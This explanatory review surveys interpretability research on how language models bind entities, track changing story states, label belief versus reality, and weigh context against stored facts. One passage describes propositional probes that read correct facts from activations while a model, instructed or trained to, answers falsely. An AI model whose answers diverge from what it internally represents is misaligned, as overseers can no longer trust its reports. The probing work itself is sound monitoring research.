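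An ID based on order is compatible with position independence, because order and position differ. Adding filler words at the start of the list pushes every box to a later position, but the first box is still first. Once the activations at a name represent "second", moving them elsewhere in the text presumably doesn't change that. In the tower story, shifting the activations at "Mara" in the question one step along this direction should make the model answer "sailor".

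### Characters who don't know what happened

Suppose a tower moves from Rome to Oslo overnight while Mara sleeps, so she still believes it is in Rome. To answer questions about both the tower's location and her belief, a model has to link each city to the tower and record whether it is the actual location or the one Mara believes.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles a simpler case. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. Unlike Mara, who has a false belief, Bob just doesn't know. Prakash and colleagues analysed 80 stories that the model answered correctly.

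In a mechanism called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as "second character". It puts one copy, the address, beside information that a later question may require, and the other, the pointer, at the token where it will need that information. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and copies the information to the pointer's token.

The model takes several steps to work out what Carla believes the cup contains. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters and objects represent their places in the order. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" contain copies of Carla's place and the cup's place, as well as coffee's own place among the drinks. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their places to the last token and uses them to find that the answer is the second drink. It retrieves the word "coffee"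 only between layers 52 and 56.

Prakash and colleagues found evidence for the intermediate step by copying activations between two stories. In the original story, beer is the first drink and coffee, the correct answer, is the second. In the other story, the correct answer is tea, the first drink. When they copied the last token's activations from the other story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them from a layer between 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activations had transferred "first drink".

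If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another lookback. It encodes this relation at the sentence that states it, and later retrieves information about Carla, probably her place in the order. Patching in activations from such a story changes the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Between layers 24 and 31, the patch works only if it covers both the sentence about visibility and the question, which is what we would expect if a pointer and an address have to match. Prakash and colleagues report the same kind of mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

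In these stories, the model finds a drink using an address that includes the character. An address could also include a fictional world, so that the model would look for the tower's location *in this story*. This is only an inference, because all the events in these stories happen in a single world.

### Stories with many characters

When a text has only two or three characters, a model can find an answer from the order in which they were introduced. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts with up to twenty groups of entities, and found that order is not enough when there are more groups. A model can answer a question such as "What does Ann love?" by three routes. In the *positional* route, the model finds Ann's place in the list and takes the food at that place. In the *lexical* route, it looks for the food that goes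 with the name Ann. In the *reflexive* route, it follows a pointer, found in an earlier step, to the food itself.

One patch can distinguish all three. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the second text into the original. The model's new answer depends on what the copied activations contain.

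| What the patch transfers | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Second place in the list | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that matters | Tea |

The positional route almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of twenty. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring positions, so the models relied more on the other two routes. Which of those they used depended on the question. Because attention runs only from later words to earlier ones, the activations at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" cannot contain information about the tea. The lexical route therefore fails for "Who loves tea?", and the models used the reflexive route instead.

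An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patch had transferred the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original text. The model did not answer "cod", which would be expected if the patch contained a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. A patch one layer later did produce "cod".

They combined the routes in a formula for the score of the item in group *i*:

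Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

The positional, lexical and reflexive routes lead to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, and the weights *w* set their strength. *N* is a bell curve that spreads the positional score over neighbouring groups, with a width σ that depends on i_P. Each of the other terms adds to the score of a single group, since 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual output probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability.

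Candidates within a story therefore compete even when no real fact interferes, and the model picks the one with the highest total. A city stored in the weights might add a fourth term to the same sum, which would produce the competition between Rome and Paris described earlier, but this is speculation because these texts contain no such conflict. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, and the lexical signal also weakened. A model could therefore lose track of a character in a novel because the text is long, rather than because it is fiction.

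### Characters with several attributes

In a story where Mara is a baker who lives in Rome and a second character is a sailor who lives in Oslo, an ID that represents only "first character" would link both "baker" and "Rome" to Mara without distinguishing her job from her home. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. If the job is listed before the home, "baker" would have the indices (1, 1), "Rome" (1, 2), "sailor" (2, 1) and "Oslo" (2, 2).

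A handful of directions in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was enough to predict the two indices. At layer 15, the attributes formed a rough grid along these directions, with one cell for each pair of indices. The fit stayed at an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, across 13 arrangements of entities and relations.

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activations around in it. The attribute's score was highest when the activations were in its own cell and fell smoothly as they moved away from the centre. Disturbing the activations within the grid reduced accuracy significantly, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. They also shifted one index at a time while the model answered analogy questions such as "Mara is to baker as Tomas is to what?" Moving the relation index one step lowered the original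 answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. In the tower story, this edit should change "sailor" to "Oslo".

The grid depends partly on meaning. Attributes had more similar representations when their relations were similar, such as two jobs that someone works in, than when their relations differed, such as a job someone works in and a job he hates. The experiment also doesn't explain how the model assigns the indices, or what happens when something changes its role, as Oslo does in the full tower story when it is first where Tomas lives and later where the tower stands.

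### Concepts without their links

These experiments search the residual stream for the links. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead identified a small part of the residual stream, the verbalizable workspace, whose contents researchers can read as words. It would be a good place to look for "Rome" and "Paris". In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the workspace also represents who does what to whom. They used sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and varied the grammar so that word order didn't reveal who did what.

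At the end of the sentence, probes on the full residual stream identified the roles with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Probes on the workspace reached only 57.3% to 58.7%. Guessing gives 50%, and probes on a random part of the residual stream with as many dimensions as the workspace reached 58.9% to 64.3%. But when Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on some pairs of people and tested them on a new pair, accuracy at this position fell below chance, even with the full residual stream. The high scores may therefore mostly reflect what the probes learned about particular people, such as doctors and nurses, rather than about roles in general.

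Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active workspace directions and compared the effect on questions about roles (who did what to whom) with the effect on questions about which person matched a professional cue. The one clear positive result was in Gemma-3-27B-IT, where removing the directions at the person's name lowered accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%. As a share of the model's original margin for the right answer, the loss was 0.275 greater for role questions than for cue questions, compared with a difference of only 0.006 when random directions were removed. The effect appeared with all three versions of the workspace tested on this model, but disappeared when the directions were removed at the end of the sentence instead.

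Qwen3.6-27B did not show this damage. Gemma-3-12B lost a similar amount at the name, but it also got worse at the professional cue, so that loss is weak evidence about binding. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than the other Gemma model and is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, and either difference could explain the result. For the tower, the safest inference is that finding both "Rome" and "Paris" in the workspace would not show which city goes with the story.

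### When the attribute contradicts what the model knows

In Feng and Steinhardt's formula, the vector b_A(k) doesn't depend on the attribute. If that holds for facts that contradict reality, a model should bind Rome to the tower as easily as it binds Rome to Mara, though this is an inference from experiments on people, boxes and drinks. "Paris" doesn't appear in the story, so no token for it can receive an ID there. If Paris competes with Rome as the answer, it would have to come from the model's weights rather than from a binding, for instance through recall when MLPs process the tower's name.

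The closest evidence comes from a test in Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper on the grid. A text places a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then adds that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. From the activations at "female", their method identified the right person with 94% accuracy. Accuracy was 95% when the text matched the stereotype, so the model's expectations barely affected the link. But the text contradicted only a stereotype, which is a loose tendency, rather than a fact about one particular thing, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The test also measured whether researchers could read the link, not whether the model answered correctly.

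None of these studies swaps binding vectors in a text that contradicts a known fact. Yamin and colleagues used premises that contradict what models learned in training, but they examined only the answers. They found that models repeatedly ignored the premise or relied on it too heavily. A model that ignores a premise may never have made the link, or it may have made the link but still answered from its weights. To help distinguish these cases, a researcher could take the text "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome and Big Ben stands in Oslo" and swap the cities' binding IDs, using vectors estimated from texts about invented people. If the model binds contradicting facts in the ordinary way, it should now put the tower in Oslo about as reliably as it makes Mara a sailor. An answer of "Paris" both before and after the swap would not show whether the model had made the link, because strong recall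 of the real fact could override it.

### Whether there is a label for the world

Even a perfect link between the tower and Rome doesn't record that the link holds only in the story. The model would also need a label for the world in which it holds. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report finding such a label in three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B). One of their texts reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." When the text mentioned the cup again, probes on Qwen recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted colour with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. The direction that distinguished the painting from reality at the cup also did so at a second object. In tests with films instead of paintings, a similar direction worked across properties such as height and wealth.

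In Qwen, replacing four dimensions of the activations, learned for this purpose, changed the model's answer from the real colour to the painted one every time. Replacing a random direction did so 58% of the time, because the patch itself leaks some of the painted colour. The gain from using the learned dimensions is therefore smaller than it first appears.

The same part of the activations also works for other departures from reality. Steele and colleagues trained the method on one kind of context, such as "if things were different", and applied the result unchanged to others, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale from 0 (a random replacement) to 1 (full control), the transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3. What the method learned from paintings, the only fictional context in this comparison, transferred less well.

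Steele and colleagues conclude that the model goes back to the original sentence to retrieve a colour. The high probe scores do not mean that the cup has its own lasting record of both colours, because with two objects in the scene, probes at one object recovered the other's colours almost as well. The small difference disappeared after about sixteen filler sentences.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied beliefs more closely in a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*. They used texts in which Anna believes that a red cup is blue. They found a part of the activations at the colour word that controls the answer without distinguishing belief from reality. After they trained it to change answers about Anna's belief, it changed answers about reality nearly as well.

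The distinction between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question. The researchers inserted a small part of the activations there from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a different colour. In every case, the model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. The insertion had changed whether the model answered about belief or reality without supplying the answer. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the part of the activations for beliefs lowered accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to 0%, and removing the part for reality lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%.

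A probe at the colour word could still distinguish believed colours from real ones, with perfect accuracy in most layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The label marking a colour as believed or real is therefore present at that word, but outside the part that controls the answer. The model may use this label to find the right colour when the question arrives, since it has to distinguish the two somehow, but this is an inference.

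Another experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* is relevant to whether a model that puts the tower in Rome will also put it in Italy. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing the part of the activations that controls the stated colour changed that colour every time but never changed the recipient, which a different part controlled. In Falcon3, changing the colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. If locations work the same way, changing the part that controls the city could make a model answer "Paris" for the city but still "Italy" for the country.

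These are the best signs so far of the label that separate storage requires, but the prompts in both papers state the real fact, while the tower story never mentions Paris. The experiments therefore show that a model can track which world each of two statements in the same text belongs to, but they don't show whether it treats what it learned in training as one of those worlds. Patching the label in the tower story, as described earlier, would test this directly.

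The label may also only distinguish reality from everything else. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two departures from reality, such as a painting and a dream, have separate labels, although larger models did have separate labels for a person's current and past beliefs. A label that means only "not real" could not help a model tell apart two stories that put the tower in different cities.

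## Reading out the state of the story as it changes

When the tower is carried to Oslo, the sentence that puts it in Rome stays in the prompt. To say where the tower is now, a model has to combine what it read at the start with what happened later. Most of the experiments on binding used texts in which nothing changes, so they don't show how it does this. They also leave open whether the model's activations hold an up-to-date picture of the story at every moment, which researchers could read without asking the model a question.

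### Beakers, keys and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried to read the state of a described world from two older models, BART and T5, using texts from Alchemy and TextWorld. Each Alchemy text lists beakers and their coloured contents, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them. TextWorld generates text games in which a player walks through rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. Both require inferring things the text leaves out. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes the key, the chest is now empty, though the text doesn't state this.

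After training the models to continue such texts, they froze the weights and trained a linear probe to judge whether propositions such as "the first beaker has two units of red" were true. The probe received an encoding of the proposition and the model's average activations at the words describing that beaker. In TextWorld, the probe used activations from every mention of an object, and it could also answer "unknown" because the player may not have looked everywhere.

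From T5's activations, the probe got every proposition right for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of the entities in TextWorld. It recovered the complete state for 14.3% of the Alchemy texts and 53.8% of the TextWorld ones. With BART's activations, it did nearly as well on single beakers and entities, but it recovered the complete state for only 7.6% of the Alchemy texts and 48.7% of the TextWorld ones.

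The figure for single beakers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most beakers end up as they began and guessing that nothing changed is right 62.7% of the time. According to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026), Kim and Schuster later found that most of the reported accuracy came from such trivial cases. The complete states are better evidence, since the same guess never gets a whole Alchemy state right. Separately, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that its tests of what models predict gave different results from probing, which suggests that the models either don't capture the state or don't use it.

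Li, Nye and Andreas tested directly whether the models use their representations of the state, by editing the activations. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other with an instruction to drain the second. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the ones from the other text. The mixture should represent both beakers as empty, which neither text does, so a sensible next instruction would involve neither beaker. T5 produced such instructions 75.4% of the time from the mixture, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% from the original texts. For BART the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%.

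This is good evidence that the two models used a representation of the beakers' current contents. It doesn't carry over easily to chat models, because the encoders in BART and T5 let every position draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The activations at "the first beaker has 2 green" can therefore include the result of an instruction three sentences later, which is impossible in a model that attends only to earlier text.

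### A probe that writes down the facts

The Alchemy probe works only on propositions that a researcher supplies. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a probe that produces its own list of propositions. The study used Tulu-2-13B, a backward-looking chat model, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

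To find the relevant words, they first train a probe for each kind of word, such as countries. The country probe has one direction *u* per country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At every token, the probe picks the country whose *u* has the largest dot product with the activations, or none if that dot product is below a threshold. For "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy.", the probes identify two names and two countries but not who lives where.

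To match them, the method needs to know whether a name and a country share a binding ID. Feng and Steinhardt's earlier experiments had estimated only the difference between two IDs, which is enough to swap them but doesn't show which name's ID belongs with which country's. The new method first erases the links. It moves the IDs of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess and gives the right country a probability of about 0.5. It then shifts the activations at the two names in opposite directions, *x* and −*x*, and those at the two countries by *y* and −*y*. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of the right answer, it rises above 0.5 only when *x* and *y* fit together as halves of the same ID. The matrix of second derivatives

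*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ *F*(*x*, *y*)

records how well every direction for names fits every direction for countries. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*. When Feng and colleagues exchanged the activations of two names within this subspace, the model exchanged their countries. The exchange also worked for a third person, although they had computed *H* from texts with only two.

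The binding subspace gives a measure of how strongly two tokens *s* and *t* are linked:

*d*(*Z*ₛ, *Z*ₜ) = *Z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *Z*ₜ

Here *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ are the activations at the two tokens, *U* contains the 50 directions, and *S* contains their strengths. For each country, food or occupation in the text, the method selects the name with the highest *d* and outputs a proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). The kind of word determines the predicate, since a country can only be where someone lives.

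Feng and colleagues trained the word probes on simple template sentences. They then tested the whole method on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote about the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table shows how well each method's list of propositions matched the true one. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

| Text | Probe | Asking the model |
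|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The probe transfers well to stories, though it makes more small mistakes than the model does when answering questions about them. The probe got all six propositions right for 55% of the stories, compared with 93% for the model's answers.

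The lower half of the table matters more here because the model gave wrong answers while its activations still contained the right facts. The "Always answer the opposite" case is the least surprising, since a model needs the right answer to avoid it. In the Spanish case, further training had changed the answers, but most of the facts could still be read from the activations. On texts that put people in jobs against gender stereotypes, such as the earlier nurse and CEO example, the probe was less biased than the answers but not free of bias. So if a model says the story's tower is in Paris, that answer alone is weak evidence that it failed to represent the tower as being in Rome.

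For the tower story before the move, a propositional probe should return

StandsIn(tower, Rome), LivesIn(Mara, Rome), WorksAs(Mara, baker), LivesIn(Tomas, Oslo), WorksAs(Tomas, sailor).

After the last sentence, the first proposition should become StandsIn(tower, Oslo), and the other four should stay the same.

The existing probe probably couldn't do this. The story has three entities, and with three people the measure *d* didn't clearly separate the second from the third. A more basic problem is that the probe collects links from the whole text. It could link the tower both to "Rome" in the first sentence, where the activations were fixed before the move, and to "Oslo" in the last. It would then list both locations without showing which is current. Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work. The propositions also lack a label for the world they belong to, which separate storage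 requires.

### Adding up the changes when the question arrives

A model could avoid outdated links by updating its representation of the story after each sentence. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for this updating and didn't find it. Their texts describe seven boxes and then change the contents with three operations: PUT adds a new object to a box, REMOVE takes one out, and MOVE transfers one to another box. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

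They trained two sets of probes on the activations at that final "the". One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether each object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy in CodeLlama-13B, where guessing gives about 12%. The second set reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives about 50%. At that point the model represents roughly what is in Box 1, and which objects the text has mentioned, but not where all of them are.

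The model might have stored the boxes' contents elsewhere, for instance at the end of each operation. Probes at the box numbers there also had high accuracy, at 88%, but only because most objects are absent from any given box. When they predicted that an object was present, they were right 13% of the time, compared with 57% at the final "the". Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model, once it reaches the question, applies the operations one after another in successive layers. If it did, earlier states of the box should be readable in earlier layers, but they weren't, so the operations seem to take effect in parallel.

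These results depend on linear probes, which could miss a representation stored in some other form. The models also weren't good at the task. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's exact contents 91.3% of the time after one change to that box and 57.3% after seven. A model that tracked boxes reliably might do it differently. Still, probes on the 70B model led to the same conclusion as those on the smaller model.

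PUT works much like ordinary binding. The model links the new object to its box, partly with different attention heads from those that handle the opening description, and it uses the same part of the activations to pass on the object's place in the order. (An attention head is one of the units within a layer that move information between positions.)

For a REMOVE instruction, the model can't go back and delete the earlier link, so it marks the object as removed at the point where the instruction names it. When the model is later asked a question, this mark lowers the object's score relative to the others. Probes could read the mark both at the object's name and at the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased it at the object's name, the model started listing the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference. The mark that affects the answer therefore records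 that the object was removed, but not which box it came from.

MOVE combines the two, with a removal mark on the object and a link to its new box.

A removal mark that doesn't record which box the object was in works as long as each object occurs only once and is never put back. Tang and colleagues wrote texts that break these conditions and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out.

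| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes "the hat" from Box 0, where there is none. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Someone removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Predicting these failures from the model's internal state and then finding them in its answers supports the removal mark more strongly than the probes alone do. Erasing the mark in one layer also brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two rows. It helped less in the last row, where the order of the two instructions matters. The larger model rarely failed there, so it must have some way to let a later PUT override an earlier removal.

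### The tower's trip to Oslo

"One night the tower is carried to Oslo" is a MOVE that doesn't mention where the tower came from. In the box texts, a MOVE always names both boxes, so the tower story also requires the model to infer the starting place, which Tang and colleagues didn't test. If the same mechanism applies, the model marks "tower" as removed and links it to "Oslo", while the link with Rome remains at the first sentence.

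The model should then correctly leave out "the Eiffel Tower" when asked which landmark stands in Rome. When asked which landmark stands in Oslo, it has to name the tower despite the removal mark. Two small changes to the story should cause more trouble. If the tower is carried back to Rome the following night, the first removal mark remains, and a model like CodeLlama-13B may name no landmark in Rome. If the story has a second Eiffel Tower in Madrid, the model may stop naming that one too after the tower in Rome is carried off.

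A question about where the tower is works differently. The model has to choose between two cities linked to the tower, and a mark on the tower can't distinguish between them, so the model needs some record of their order.

### Whether later studies agree

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps, which a removal mark can't handle. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then the contents of R and S are swapped. Nothing leaves the scene, so suppressing an object would produce wrong answers.

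In four Gemma and Llama models, they patched activations between pairs of prompts to trace where the answer comes from. The word "sock" reaches the answer directly from the opening description, which still places it in Box S. Information about the boxes takes a longer route, through the swap sentence and the question. If *k* is the ID of the box in the question, the swap works like a redirection applied at the last moment:

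ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

The question about Box R starts with ID 0. The swap redirects it to ID 1 without changing the original links, so the model retrieves the object that has had ID 1 from the start.

Patching at the end of the swap sentence had some effect, but only on the answer about the box the patch applied to. Patching just before the answer had a stronger effect and changed answers about all three boxes. The model therefore has some information about the swap before the question, but mostly applies it afterwards. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to answer with 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

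The evidence that the heads match IDs is less consistent across models. Attention compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys at earlier positions. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the ID in either the query or the keys often redirected attention to the wrong pair, and changing both mostly cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match IDs. In the two Llama models, attention depended mostly on the keys, and the two changes didn't cancel.

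Oh and Demberg see their result as agreeing with that of Tang and colleagues, and the two do agree on timing. Both find that the model stores notes about each change at the sentence that describes it and applies them mainly when the question arrives. They differ on what the notes contain. A removal mark concerns an object wherever it is, whereas a note about a swap has to connect two particular boxes. Models may well use different shortcuts for different verbs, so "is carried to" could have its own. Oh and Demberg tested only swaps, mostly a single swap among three boxes.

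Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the boxes with something closer to a story. In one text, Lila tidies her room, puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The harder texts have up to four objects and four locations. Human readers had 40 seconds to read the text and 15 to answer the question. They typed the right location 87.2% of the time on the simplest texts and 65.0% on the hardest they saw. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made hardly any mistakes at any level of difficulty. Pythia, a family of small models, reached the human level at 410 million parameters when scored by which of two continuations the model gave the higher probability.

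Replacing the objects with nonsense words or with absurd objects, such as a volcano in a basket, changed accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points. This is encouraging for stories that depart from reality, although a volcano in a basket violates general expectations about size rather than contradicting a particular fact the model has learned.

These scores can be reconciled with the failures on boxes because Drożdż and Heilbron ask where an object ended up, while the box tasks require a model to say what a place contains. In a text like Lila's, a reader can find the last sentence about the bookmark and take the place it was moved to, without updating the contents of the place it left. A model could therefore score highly either by gathering the information when asked or by keeping track of the story's state as it reads. The study can't distinguish between these because it examines only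 answers. For the tower story, researchers should ask both "Where is the Eiffel Tower now?" and "Which landmark is in Rome now?", because a model may answer only the first correctly.

### Rules that long stories break

A model that writes a story has to keep track of the story's state without anyone asking about it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models from 2025 and earlier write stories in response to 2,000 prompts, most with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, searched the stories for contradictions and had to quote both conflicting passages. One category of contradiction concerns the world of the story, including its basic rules, social norms and geography. In one example given to o4-mini, a single major spell exhausts whoever casts it, but six chapters later a character casts three without effort.

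Such errors were rare in the best models and less common than wrong details or muddled timelines. The checker found 0.003 of them per 10,000 words for GPT-5, which is about one in three million words, and 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about one in 230,000. The worst model, MiniMax-M1, broke its world about once in 27,000 words. The real rates are probably higher. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, the checker missed 45% of them overall and 43% of those about the world. (Two professional writers did far worse, each finding fewer than one in five on average.)

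Geographical contradictions had the widest gap between the original fact and its violation, averaging 31% of the story's length, compared with 23% for basic rules. Li, Guo and colleagues infer that geography requires robust long-range memory. But two points picked at random in a text are on average a third of its length apart, so a 31% gap is about what chance would produce and doesn't show that distance causes the errors.

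If models retrieve a story's facts only when the text cues them, that would explain why they break its rules. A question about the tower names the tower, which gives attention something to match. A scene in which a character casts three spells contains no question about exhaustion, so the rule has an effect only if the word "spell" cues the model to retrieve it. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation or distinguish a forgotten rule from leakage. In another of its examples, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. The model may have lost track of the period, or knowledge of the present day may have affected the text while the model still represented the period.

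### What "the state of the story" can mean

The box experiments suggest that a model stores information from each sentence of a story at that sentence's own words and combines it when needed, rather than keeping an updated record of the story's current state. On this view, the state of the story at a given moment is the set of answers the model would give if asked about it then. This state is a real property of the model, since the stored information and the weights determine the answers, but it need not be contained in any single place in the activations.

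Such a state doesn't have to be coherent. A person who moves the tower to Oslo on a mental map of the story also removes it from Rome, but a model that computes each answer separately can place the tower in Oslo when answering one question and in Rome when answering another. Its activations need not encode a single location. To find the state, researchers need to ask about the same fact in several ways or probe the activations after several different questions. If a probe didn't find Oslo at the end of the story's last sentence, that wouldn't show that the model had missed the move.

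Models can also track the state of the story in writing. A model that reasons step by step may write "the tower is now in Oslo" before it answers, and can then read the current location from its own text. Tang and colleagues suggest this is partly why written reasoning helps with such tasks. Their finding that no running state exists applies to what a model computes internally between reading the story and producing the first word of its answer.

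During that stretch, the model doesn't seem to overwrite the story's outdated facts. The sock keeps its first ID after the swap, and a removed jar reappears in the answer when researchers erase the mark that flags it as removed. The link between the tower and Rome should likewise remain after the move to Oslo. The link to Paris might also remain but be suppressed, although it comes from the model's weights and no sentence in the story tells the model to remove it.

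## What happens to the real-world fact when the story contradicts it

Paris never appears in the tower story, so a model can get it only from its weights, whereas it can copy Rome from the text. If the story again stops before the night of the move, and the next sentence breaks off at "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the model has two sources for the next word. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict and have studied it almost entirely with bare false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", rather than with fiction.

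### How both cities add to the score

The model recalls Paris by the route that Meng and colleagues proposed for real facts. Information passes from the MLPs at the tower's name to the attention heads at the end of the prompt. Copying Rome takes fewer steps. An attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the word "Rome" and adds a vector that makes "Rome" more likely to come next.

Both processes add to the residual stream at the last token. The model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing that stream with a vector for the word. If *u*_w is the vector for word *w* and *L* is the last layer, the score, called a logit, is (again leaving out the rescaling)

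score(*w*) = *u*_w · *h*_L = *u*_w · *h*₀ + *u*_w · (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + … + *u*_w · (*a*_L + *m*_L).

Each *a* is itself a sum over that layer's attention heads, so researchers can calculate how much a single head adds to the score of "Paris". They can also compare the word vectors with the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which words it favours there, a method known as the logit lens. The gap between two scores determines how much more probable one word is than the other:

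*P*(Paris) / *P*(Rome) = e^(score(Paris) − score(Rome)).

The scores in this table are invented, but all three kinds of head appear in the experiments below.

| Part of the model | Rome | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head, which attends to "Rome" | +6 | 0 |
| Recall head, which attends to "Eiffel Tower" | 0 | +4 |
| Suppressing head, which attends to "Rome" | −2 | 0 |
| Everything else | +3 | +4 |
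| Total | 7 | 8 |

Paris scores one point higher than Rome, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable. If a researcher halves the output of the recall head, Paris drops to 6 and the answer becomes Rome. Switching off the suppressing head instead raises Rome to 9, and the answer again becomes Rome, although Paris's score hasn't changed. A changed answer therefore shows that a head matters, but not whether the real fact got weaker. In a real model, later layers also react to the change, so the effects don't simply add up.

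### The first experiments on single heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested small models on prompts that state a false capital for a country and then ask for its capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b answered with the false capital 26% of the time and the real one 43% of the time. Yu and colleagues describe a false answer as overwriting what the model learned. By this they mean only that the model answered "London" when asked for Poland's capital, not that "Warsaw" had disappeared from its activations.

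They calculated each head's contribution to the two scores and found one head, in layer 15, that consistently favoured the real capital. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of false capitals rose to 86.2% (88% according to the paper's abstract). The negative multiplier made the head push against the real capital, whereas multiplying by zero would only have switched it off. The experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it alone.

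Steering the model toward the real capitals was harder. Turning the same head up raised their share only to 50%, perhaps because the MLPs do much of the recalling. The head also turned out to promote geographical words in general rather than true answers. On facts from other fields, such as which company makes a product, the same adjustment made both the true and the false answer less common and produced more invalid ones.

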